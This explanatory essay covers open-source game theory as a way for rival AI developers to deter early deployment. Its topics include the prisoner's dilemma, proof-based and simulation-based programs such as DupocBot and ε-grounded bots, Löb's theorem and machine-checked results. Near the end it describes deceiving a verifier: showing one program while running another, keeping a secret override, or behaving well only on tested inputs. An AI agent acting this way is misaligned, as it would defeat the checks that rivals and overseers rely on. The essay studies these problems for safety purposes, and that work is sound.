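# Can AI developers and their systems hold each other back from early deployment by reading or simulating each other's code?

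## Why developers may deploy too early, and why promises do not stop them

In an AI race, several developers (companies or states that build AI systems) each try to be first with a system more capable than their rivals'. Being first brings money and power, and a developer can usually get there sooner by spending less time on safety. People who study such races fear that a developer will deploy an advanced system before anyone knows how to control it, because it expects a rival to do the same a month later. No developer wants this outcome. The usual remedies are laws, treaties and inspections, but game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suggests another. Each developer, or an AI system acting for it, would examine the other's decision-making program and hold back if it found that the other would too. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative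 and uncooperative institution designs*, call the study of agents that can read each other's programs open-source game theory. They apply the idea to institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws.

The pressure to hurry is partly commercial. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that in every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, so nobody wants to slow down first, even if everyone agrees that slowing down would be safer. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. OpenAI has also held back alone, pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Such pauses may set companies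 back further in the future. Today a company that pauses for a month loses about a month's lead, but Rodriguez expects that a rival whose AI systems did all of its research could fit several months of work into the same month, though nobody knows whether automated research would go that fast.

Rivalry between states adds to the pressure to deploy early. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that he still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the passage and disagrees, preferring an early pause and then a hard push for an international deal. Among the harms of a race, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists less time for the alignment problem (getting a system to pursue what its makers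 intend), resources drawn away from safety research, and more secrecy. Secrecy makes remedies that rely on openness harder, because a developer that hides its work also hides the evidence that it is holding back.

### The example race

In a hypothetical race, two developers, A and B, each choose either to Wait, which means holding back deployment until the system is safer, or to Rush, which means deploying early. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. One developer wins and gets 100 points, while the other gets 0, unless deployment ends in catastrophe, in which case both get 0. The points represent how much a developer values an outcome, for whatever reason. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them.

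| Actions | Chance of a safe outcome | Chance that A wins | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Wait | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 | 45 |
| A Rushes, B Waits | 0.6 | 0.8 | 48 | 12 |
| A Waits, B Rushes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | 48 |
| Both Rush | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | 15 |

An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 100 times the chance of safety times the chance of winning, so a developer that Rushes while its rival Waits has an expected payoff of 100 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 48.

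If B Waits, A gets 45 points by Waiting and 48 by Rushing. If B Rushes, A gets 12 by Waiting and 15 by Rushing. Rushing gives A 3 more points in either case, so game theorists call it strictly dominant. The same is true for B, so both Rush and get 15 each, when they would have got 45 each by Waiting. The chance of catastrophe is then 70%, compared with 10% if both Waited. A developer that Rushes while its rival Waits gains 3 points and lowers the rival's payoff by 33.

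This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with these payoffs a hundred times in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the prison story.

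The dilemma is defined by the order of the payoffs, T > R > P > S. T is the temptation payoff for defecting (here, Rushing) alone, R the reward when both cooperate (here, Wait), P the punishment when both defect, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. In the example race the order is 48 > 45 > 15 > 12. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to have a reason to Rush. It does not have to be malicious or know what the other player wants.

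A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player would gain by switching alone. Both developers Waiting is not an equilibrium, because either can go from 45 to 48 by switching to Rush. One Rushing while the other Waits is not an equilibrium either, because the one that Waits can go from 12 to 15 by switching to Rush. Both Rushing is an equilibrium, because a developer that switches to Wait drops from 15 to 12. It is the only equilibrium, even though each developer would get 45 instead of 15 if both Waited.

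This result depends a fair amount on the invented numbers. If a developer that Rushed alone won 75% of the time instead of 80%, Rush and Wait would have equal payoffs, and below 75% Wait would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Whether real AI developers face payoffs of this kind is also disputed. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that a high enough risk of catastrophe changes the game, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists a decade of formal models that address the question.

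### Why a promise to Wait fails

Suppose A sincerely promises B to Wait. A gives up nothing by promising, and a developer that meant to Rush would make the same promise if it hoped to slow B down. B therefore learns almost nothing from hearing it. The promise also leaves A's four payoffs unchanged. When A decides, Rush still gives it 3 points more than Wait, and B knows this.

Even if B believes that A will Wait, B will Rush, because Rushing gives B 48 rather than 45. If A's promise were unbreakable but B remained free to choose, A would have to Wait, B would still Rush, and A would get 12, the worst payoff in the race. To help, a promise would have to be binding and also depend on what B does.

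Binding promises do exist. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how future AI systems might bind themselves, uses the standard example of chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, and the other driver can see this. The essay also reports a common view in international relations that states struggle to avoid conflict indefinitely because they cannot reliably bind themselves to peace, even when all of them would prefer it. Without enforceable commitments, they keep paying for arms races and monitoring.

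An outside enforcer would solve the problem with a small fine. Deducting 4 points for Rushing would lower its payoffs from 48 to 44 and from 15 to 11, making Wait better in both cases. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, raised the general point with Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AI systems, that people in real life talk things over and build enforcement mechanisms. Oesterheld mostly agreed. He replied that the plain one-shot dilemma has a single equilibrium, and that enforcement is one way to add a better one. Playing the game repeatedly is another, since a player can punish today's defection tomorrow.

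The race that people fear most, between two rival states, may have neither a court to enforce promises nor a second round in which to punish a broken one. No court has authority over both states, and the winner of a race to a vastly capable system might be beyond the reach of any court. The case for reading each other's code is weaker for two companies under one government, where ordinary regulation looks simpler. Rodriguez concludes that someone has to set rules that apply to all the companies at once.

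### Conditional commitments and linked decisions

A conditional commitment binds a party to act in a certain way if the other party does the same or has bound itself to do so. In the example race, each developer might adopt the rule "Wait if the other has adopted this rule, and otherwise Rush". If both adopt it, both Wait and get 45. If only one adopts it, that developer Rushes, and the other can get at most 15. Each developer therefore does better by adopting the rule if the other does, provided that each can tell whether the other has really adopted it and neither can drop it afterwards.

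In the laboratory race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's earlier choices and on who was ahead, and those behind leaned towards Unsafe. This is thin evidence about companies or governments, but it suggests that willingness to hold back is often conditional even without a formal rule, and that a developer that thinks it is losing will be the hardest to hold to any rule.

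Some proposals for real pauses are conditional too. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a plan in which one company stops its capability research and resumes if the others do not follow. He concedes that conditional pauses are not simply easier to ask for, because a company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about how its rivals are responding, and companies do not usually act on such evidence. The hope is that readable programs could replace this evidence with something closer to proof.

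Two decisions are linked if they cannot vary independently, either because one depends on the other or because both come from the same reasoning. If the link ensures that both developers act the same way, the payoffs of 48 and 12 in the example race cannot occur, and each developer gets 45 if both Wait or 15 if both Rush. A much weaker link can still make Waiting better. If B's action matches A's with probability p, whichever action A takes, then A expects 12 + 33p from Waiting and 48 − 33p from Rushing, so Waiting is better when p exceeds 6/11, or about 55%.

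The most direct way to link two decisions is for each side's program to read the other's source code before either acts. It may be possible to prove from the code how a program will behave. Critch and colleagues start with two trivial cases, CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. Their behavior is obvious from their code. More interesting programs choose their action based on what they can prove about each other. A pair of programs is called a program equilibrium if neither side would gain by replacing its own program.

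Simulation is an alternative to proof in which one program runs a copy of the other and observes the result. This requires a working copy and enough computing time. A run shows what the program does with the inputs it received, whereas a proof can cover every input. If two programs each begin by running the other, neither will finish unless something breaks the loop.

A link can also come from a judgment made after the race, without anyone having access to another's code beforehand. *how ldt helps reduce the ai arms race* describes two chief executives, Alice and Bob, each racing to build a superintelligence that would remake the world as its maker wants. The winner has the new system work out whether the loser would have kept a bargain to slow down and share, and the loser's wishes are given weight only if so. Bob might fool Alice today, but on this argument he could not fool her superintelligence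 later, so his chance of a share depends on whether he really would keep the bargain.

Reading or simulating a program today can show what it will do next year, because the program specifies an action for every later date and state of knowledge. Unlike a promise about one act, a program returns actions that depend on its inputs, which can include the date, the latest safety results and anything learned about the rival. For example, a program might have three instructions: Wait while the safety tests fail, deploy once they pass, and Rush if the rival has already deployed. Someone who reads these instructions in January can work out what the program will do in October in each case, without knowing which case will arise. This assumes that the same program is running in October and that the developer still lets it control the decision.

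### Two views of rational choice

Whether a link gives a developer a reason to Wait depends partly on an old philosophical dispute. According to causal decision theory, one should choose the act that will cause the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who think alike, know that they do, and have no contact. One twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates but does not cause it, so under causal decision theory each should defect. In the example race, twins who followed this theory would get 15 each.

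Logical decision theory is a family of views on which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Twins share a procedure, so each in effect chooses between 45 for both and 15 for both, and each Waits. An agent has no such reason to Wait against a rival whose decision has no link to its own. But the rival need not be a perfect twin. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* mentions problems in which even small correlations are enough to change the decision.

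The two views differ less when programs can read each other than they do in the case of the twins. If A publishes its program before B chooses, the program causally affects B's choice, so a causal decision theorist can recommend writing a conditional commitment into it. Keeping that commitment is harder for the theorist to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar split in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the chooser to take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. A causal decision theorist can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to leave the thousand, and still hold that leaving it is irrational once the box has been filled or left empty. A developer would be in the same position after its rival had read the program and irrevocably chosen to Wait, because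 Rushing would still score 3 points more.

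## Programs that wait when they can verify that the other will wait

A developer has a reason to Rush even after its rival has committed to Wait. It can guard against rushing by handing the decision to a program, showing the program to the rival beforehand, and giving up the power to overrule it. The developer then chooses only which program to submit, and this choice affects what the rival does because the rival's program reads the submission before acting.

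Game theorists call this arrangement a program game. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and its formal treatment to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. Howard started from an older argument that two completely rational players who know everything about their situation should cooperate even if they play only once. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld dates the first proposal to around 1984 and thinks people reinvented it about three times.

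In the example race, each developer submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns either Wait or Rush. If A submits program a and B submits program b, then a reads b and returns the action run(a, b), while b reads a and returns run(b, a). A's payoff is u(run(a, b), run(b, a)), where u is A's payoff in the race for that pair of actions. The pair (a, b) is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the developers choose programs instead of actions.

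*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also requires every program to halt with an action, whatever program it reads. The available programs always include one that Waits against every program and one that Rushes against every program. Making code readable adds better equilibria, but two programs that always Rush are still in equilibrium, because no program scores more than 15 against one that always Rushes.

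Tennenholtz was mainly thinking of software that does business over the internet. Critch and colleagues explain that in 2010 Adam Kalai and three co-authors built a similar model for commitments between human institutions, such as legal contracts, and let players pick their program at random or keep it secret. Some businesses already make such commitments without computers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. Undercutting them wins few customers, so every seller does best to charge the monopoly price, which benefits the sellers at everyone else's expense.

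### Waiting only with an exact copy

The simplest program that can sustain an agreement Waits if the other program's code is identical to its own, and Rushes otherwise. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it CliqueBot. If both developers submit it, each program finds an exact copy of itself, so both Wait and each developer gets 45.

Suppose A submits a different program while B keeps the identical-code program. Whatever A's new program does, B's program detects the difference and Rushes, so A gets 12 if its program Waits and 15 if it Rushes. Deviating therefore lowers A's payoff from 45 to at most 15. A cannot get the 48 points for Rushing alone, because it would have to change its code to Rush against B's program, and any change makes B's program Rush too. This conditional commitment works in a single game without a court to enforce it.

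Suppose that A and B agree to submit this program, and an engineer at B adds a comment to the file, such as "checked on Tuesday". Computers ignore comments, so the program works as before, but the two files are no longer identical, so both programs Rush. Each developer gets 15 instead of 45, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 70%, even though both developers meant to Wait.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the added comment as its example, and notes that a version in C++ and a version in Python would also defect against each other. Oesterheld told Filan that an extra space would be enough to make the programs defect, as would rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls such equilibria "very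 brittle". Two developers could agree on the exact text in advance, and Oesterheld accepts that this would sometimes work. Such an agreement would be much harder for two AI companies that write their systems separately and keep updating them.

Nakayama relaxes the test by generalising Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well as exact copies, so that a wider class of programs can cooperate. Relaxing the test carelessly is dangerous, though. Filan once entered a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament in which, he thought, the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway. A better test would depend on what the other program does.

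### Waiting on a proof

Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed programs that try to prove things about each other. They developed the idea at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. The central example is a program that Critch calls FairBot and that later papers call DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It has a search limit k, and in the race it works as follows:

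1. Read the other program's source code.
2. Go through every string of up to k characters, and check whether any of them is a valid proof that the other program Waits when it reads this one.
3. If one of them is, Wait.
4. If none of them is, Rush.

A proof here is a text in a fixed formal system, such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so a system about numbers can express claims about both. Software can check each step of such a proof.

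Against a program that always Waits, DupocBot will Wait if the proof-length limit k is large enough to fit a proof that the other program Waits. If k is 10, no proof fits, and DupocBot Rushes even though the other program would have Waited. It is easy to set a large k, but not to search all the proofs it allows. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough for a proof that a program that always defects will defect.

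Adding a comment no longer destroys the agreement, because the proof is about the other program's action, which the comment does not change. Changing the spaces, variable names or programming language doesn't destroy it either, as long as the proof still fits within k characters.

### Why two such programs Wait

When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both programs Wait if k is large enough. Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups, and about 95% predicted that both would Rush. Each copy Waits only if it can prove that the other Waits, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. Neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches should end without finding a proof.

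The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. Write ⊢ P for "the formal system proves P", and □P for the statement, expressed inside the system, that P has a proof. The theorem is:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

In words, if the system can prove that P is true if P has a proof, then the system can prove P.

A sound system, meaning one that proves only true statements, can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" (□P → P) only for statements P that it can prove anyway. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. If a system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem it could prove the hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis is false, the system could then prove a false statement, so it would not be sound.

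Let P be the statement that DupocBot Waits when it reads a copy of itself. The statement □P → P is easy to prove from DupocBot's code. If P has a proof that fits within the limit, the search finds it and DupocBot Waits, so P is true. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. If that proof fits within the limit, both copies find it and Wait, and each developer gets 45. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives this derivation for FairBot, without the limit on proof length.

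The theorem can seem like a trick, so it helps to see how its proof escapes the regress. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then P". The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can verify that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof of P.
2. If P has a proof, then P is true. This is the assumption □P → P, which DupocBot's code guarantees.
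3. So if Ψ has a proof, then P is true. But that is just what Ψ says, so steps 1 and 2 amount to a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, P is true.

The system can carry out all four steps itself, so it proves P. Neither program has to finish its search before the other can start.

Oesterheld described to Filan a variant with easier logic, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". Against an exact copy, both halves of the quoted statement are identical, so the proof is trivial. Critch and colleagues call the variant CIMCIC and prove that, with a large enough limit, it cooperates with both DupocBot and itself.

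### Why a rival cannot take advantage

DupocBot Waits only after finding a proof that the other program Waits. If the formal system is sound, that proof is correct, so DupocBot never Waits while the other program Rushes, and DupocBot's developer never gets 12. This holds against every program, including one written by someone who has studied DupocBot's code.

The same fact makes two DupocBots a program equilibrium. Suppose B replaces its DupocBot while A keeps its own. If A's program Waits against the replacement, the replacement must Wait too, and B gets 45. If A's program Rushes, B gets 15 or 12. B therefore can't get 48 with any replacement.

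The table gives A's payoff for each pairing of four programs, with A's program in the row and B's in the column. It assumes that k is large enough, and the numbers follow from the payoffs of the example race.

| A's program | B always Waits | B always Rushes | B uses CliqueBot | B uses DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Wait | 45 | 12 | 12 | 45 |
| Always Rush | 48 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| CliqueBot | 48 | 15 | 45 | 15 |
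| DupocBot | 45 | 15 | 15 | 45 |

CliqueBot and DupocBot each get 45 against themselves but only 15 against each other. CliqueBot Rushes because DupocBot's code differs from its own, so DupocBot finds no proof that CliqueBot Waits and Rushes too. Two developers that both want a conditional commitment can still fail to hold each other back if they pick incompatible ones.

Critch uses the result to challenge causal decision theory. If two of these programs run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time, neither answer has a causal effect on the other, so a causal decision theorist might say that one program would do better to print "defect". But it is logically impossible for any program to defect while FairBot cooperates with it. A program that defected would have had different code, and FairBot's search would have failed. The developer benefits because the rival's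 program reads the developer's code before either program decides.

DupocBot Rushes against any program whose Waiting it cannot verify, including one that would have Waited. In that case DupocBot's developer gets 48 and the other gets 12. Critch and colleagues regard this as a useful incentive because it rewards code that others can easily analyse and does not reward "spaghetti code". The same incentive would penalise a developer whose safest system is hard to analyse.

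### Proofs that fit on a real computer

The programs of *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* can search through proofs of any length. No physical computer can do that, and a search without a limit need never end, so a program that finds no proof might never get round to Rushing. Critch therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement that mentions the limit k, and write □ₖ for "has a proof of at most k characters". In its simplest form, his theorem is:

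If ⊢ for every k, □ₖ p(k) → p(k), then there is a threshold k̂ such that ⊢ for every k > k̂, p(k).

For DupocBot, p(k) is the statement that the program with limit k Waits against its copy. A proof fits within the limit because the number k takes very few characters to write. A limit of a million has 20 binary digits, and a limit of a trillion has 40. The proof grows only at about this rate as k increases, so above some threshold the limit is more than large enough for it.

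Critch also shows that the two programs need not be alike. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and if it allows longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer. Any two fair programs cooperate once both their search limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. Developers would need this result because they could then write their programs in different languages, with different search limits, and still reach 45.

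Even a short proof can take far too long to find by going through strings in alphabetical order, because with 100 possible characters there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50. But the theorem holds for any search order, and Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the known proof first, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. Developers could in principle work out the proof together and attach it to their programs, which would then only have to check it.

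Programs can also cooperate without being certain that the other will. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. When two such programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%. This helps if programs make random choices, but it still requires a proof about the probability, which is hard to obtain for a messy real system.

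### Small changes that reverse the outcome

DupocBot Rushes unless it has proof that the other program will Wait. A program that seems more cooperative would Wait unless it found proof that the other will Rush. Critch and colleagues call this program CUPOD, and later work calls it CupodBot. It never Rushes against a rival that Waits. But when two CupodBots with large limits face each other, both Rush, and their developers get 15 each.

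The proof is the same as before with the actions swapped. If there is a short enough proof that CupodBot Rushes against its copy, CupodBot finds it and Rushes. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. Oesterheld explained to Filan that the logic doesn't depend on which action is the good one. A program that does A if it finds a proof that the other program does A, and otherwise does B, will do A against a copy of itself, whatever A is.

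Critch and colleagues argue that two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If both would turn hostile once they could predict one, becoming transparent to each other could cause a conflict. They therefore recommend that institutions about to become transparent first change their internal rules to resemble DupocBot's.

They also imagine a "cooperative affidavit" for two institutions that have made this change and inspected each other. Both sign a document stating that each will cooperate once it learns that the other will, that both can see this from the attached inspection records, and that both will therefore cooperate. The document would work by triggering rules that each institution already follows. It is not a contract, and nobody enforces it. For two AI companies, nearly all the difficulty would be in the inspection.

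Even specialists get such cases wrong. Critch and colleagues included a program called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". As an easy exercise, they asked what happens when DIMCID meets a program that always cooperates, and answered that both would cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against every opponent. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the sentence it is searching for. Finding that proof would make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists whatever the opponent does.

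### Results that a computer has checked

Mistakes like this are a good reason to have a computer check the arguments. Duclaux and colleagues did so in November 2026 with Lean 4, a language in which a small core program, the kernel, verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Critch and his co-authors had left their formal system partly unspecified, listing only the properties it needed. Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific system, Peano Arithmetic plus two symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". An added axiom makes one symbol stand for 0 and the other for 1, without settling which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols it contains.

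This symmetry between the actions let them settle what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same search limit. Critch and his co-authors had conjectured that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, but they could not prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, but the formal system they used did not guarantee that swapping the actions in one proof would give another valid proof of the same length. In the new system it does. The argument is then short:

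- Swapping the actions turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so the two must act differently from each other.
- DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects.
- So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the search limit.

In the race, the developer with DupocBot would get 48 and the one with CupodBot would get 12. CupodBot Waits, but DupocBot never finds a proof that it will, so DupocBot does not Wait. Two conditional programs designed with good intentions therefore won't always both Wait.

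AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, over about two months. Duclaux and colleagues wrote the definitions and the statements to be proved, and they argue that it does not matter who wrote a proof if the kernel accepts it. A reader still has to check that the ten basic definitions mean what they should. The work also strengthens the basis for Critch's bounded theorem, which assumed that the effort the system needs to verify its own proofs is roughly proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system and show that it is enough.

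The outcome is known for 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open question in logic about how long a proof that a search fails must be. For example, one program runs a search to test whether its opponent has the exact text of CupodBot, and defects only if it does. Against DupocBot that search fails, so the program cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove within its own limit that the search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof is short enough. If it is, both developers get 45 in the race; otherwise DupocBot's developer gets 48 and the other gets 12.

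The same open question affects PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and also defects against a program that always defects. The second condition lets it take advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a version with a search limit, which Critch and his co-authors had listed as an unsolved problem, but whether two copies of this version cooperate or defect depends on the open question. DupocBot's cooperation with itself does not depend on that question, so DupocBot is a much safer basis for an agreement. Duclaux and colleagues also extend the theory to programs that have only partial information about each other.

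### Future inputs, and what has to be true

A proof can also cover a program that has to decide every week for years. If the program's first instruction is to return Wait whenever a safety test has failed, a short proof can show that it returns Wait on every date and for every set of results that includes a failure.

Testing cannot give the same assurance as a proof. Duclaux and colleagues observe that if a player knows its rival will see only how its program behaves on a set of test inputs, the player can change the program's behaviour on every other input without detection. For example, a program could Wait on every date the rival tested and Rush on the first untested date, which a proof covering all dates would rule out.

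All of this depends on each developer running the program it shows. Suppose A shows DupocBot but secretly runs a program that always Rushes. B's program finds a valid proof about DupocBot and Waits, so A gets 48 and B gets 12. The same would happen if A ran DupocBot but kept a way to overrule it. The inputs must also be genuine, since a program that Waits when tests fail will deploy if someone feeds it false results.

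The formal system must also be sound, and the software that checks proofs must be free of serious bugs. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a program which Rushes will Wait. A rival that found such a flaw could write a program to exploit it, so DupocBot's safety depends on its proof checker. Running out of computing time is less dangerous for DupocBot's developer, because DupocBot then Rushes. But if both developers run out of computing time, both Rush, and they are back at 15 points each. The programs must also halt before the deployment deadline. A limit on proof length guarantees this only if the computer can finish the search in time.

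The proof-based approach also requires proving something about the programs that real developers use. Oesterheld told Filan that he likes the approach but wonders for which programs such proofs are possible in practice. Filan takes the proofs as a model of parties with good beliefs about each other. He hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for those beliefs too, but does not know whether it does.

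## Programs that wait after simulating each other

It is very hard to prove anything about a large neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems. Cooper and colleagues therefore study programs that simulate each other, which can be done without knowing how the other program works.

The simplest such program simulates how the other program acts when reading it, then copies that action. This works if only one developer submits it. If A submits this program, B gets 45 by submitting one that always Waits and 15 by submitting one that always Rushes, so B Waits. But if both developers submit it, each simulation starts another and neither program ever returns an action.

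### Stopping by chance

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this by adding one line at the start. The new program has a small probability ε (the Greek letter epsilon) of cooperating without looking at the other program. In the race, this ε-grounded program works as follows:

1. With probability ε, Wait.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this one as its input.
3. Return the same action as the other program.

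Suppose both developers submit it with ε = 0.05. A's program has a 5% chance of Waiting at once. Otherwise it runs B's program, which also has a 5% chance of Waiting at once and otherwise runs A's, and so on. Eventually one run Waits without starting another. Each earlier run copies the action of the run it started, so A's program Waits. B's program Waits for the same reason, and each developer gets 45. Counting the first run, the chain has an average of 1/ε = 20 runs. About 0.6% of chains exceed 100 runs, but the probability that a chain never ends is zero.

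If B submits a program that always Rushes, A's program Waits with probability ε, here 5%, and otherwise Rushes. B gets 48 when A Waits and 15 when A Rushes, an average of 15 + 33ε, or 16.65. B would have got 45 by Waiting. A averages 14.85, slightly less than the 15 it would have got by always Rushing, a loss that DupocBot never incurs.

B can't gain by Rushing some of the time either. If B's program Rushes with probability q, this raises B's payoff by 3q points, but A's program then Rushes with probability (1 − ε)q, which lowers it by 33(1 − ε)q points. The loss is at least as large as the gain whenever ε is at most 10/11, so two ε-grounded programs are a program equilibrium for any ε a developer would seriously consider.

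A larger ε shortens the chain but makes Rushing less costly for the rival:

| ε | Average number of runs | Payoff of a rival that always Rushes | Payoff of the developer using the ε-grounded program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 15.33 | 14.97 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 16.65 | 14.85 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 21.60 | 14.40 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 31.50 | 13.50 |

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* criticises the potentially long run times. Oesterheld agreed with Filan that the back-and-forth is wasteful. He suggested that a clever compiler (software that turns source code into something a computer can run) could detect what the two programs are doing and skip to the result. But this would require some analysis of the rival's code, and simulation is most useful when such analysis is hard.

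The ε-grounded program also Waits against a program that Waits unconditionally, giving up the 3 points it could gain by Rushing. Filan found this a bit sad, but Oesterheld wasn't sure it was a mistake, because a rival might pick its program at random from a set in which one program always cooperates and another cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. A program that exploited the first would then lose out against the second. In the AI race, a simpler reason to accept the lost points is that Rushing against a developer that Waits raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 40%.

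### An imaginary repeated game

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The ε-grounded program does the same within a single game. The run that Waits outright corresponds to the first round, and each run that copies it corresponds to a later round. The chance of another simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to the chance of another round in which the opponent can punish a defection.

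Only the last of these rounds happens. The earlier ones are predictions of what the programs would have done, and nobody receives a payoff from them.

Oesterheld shows that the same method turns other strategies for repeated games into programs, as long as the strategy responds only to the opponent's last move. The program keeps useful properties of the strategy, such as how little an opponent can gain by exploiting it. The method doesn't cover strategies with a longer memory, such as grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. A program would need several simulations to reconstruct that history, and if each of those started several more, the process might never end.

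### Simulation against proof

Two developers may not choose the same method. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that the ε-grounded program and DupocBot cooperate with each other. The argument needs two facts:

- If there is a proof that the ε-grounded program Waits against DupocBot, DupocBot finds it and Waits.
- If DupocBot Waits, the ε-grounded program Waits too, either outright or by copying.

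Together they show that if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program Waits, it does Wait. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so both programs Wait and each developer gets 45. Oesterheld assumes that DupocBot can search through proofs of any length, and treats a real computer's limit on proof length as a minor detail.

PrudentBot also requires proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects, which the ε-grounded program doesn't always do. Oesterheld therefore relaxes this requirement to defecting with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 95% when ε is 0.05. If θ were 99%, PrudentBot would Rush, and its developer would get 16.65 while the other got 14.85. A developer that expects strict rivals therefore has to choose a small ε and accept longer chains.

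CliqueBot still Rushes against all of these programs. But developers choosing between proof and simulation no longer have to pick the same method, which removes one way for two well-meaning developers to end up with 15 each.

### Three or more developers

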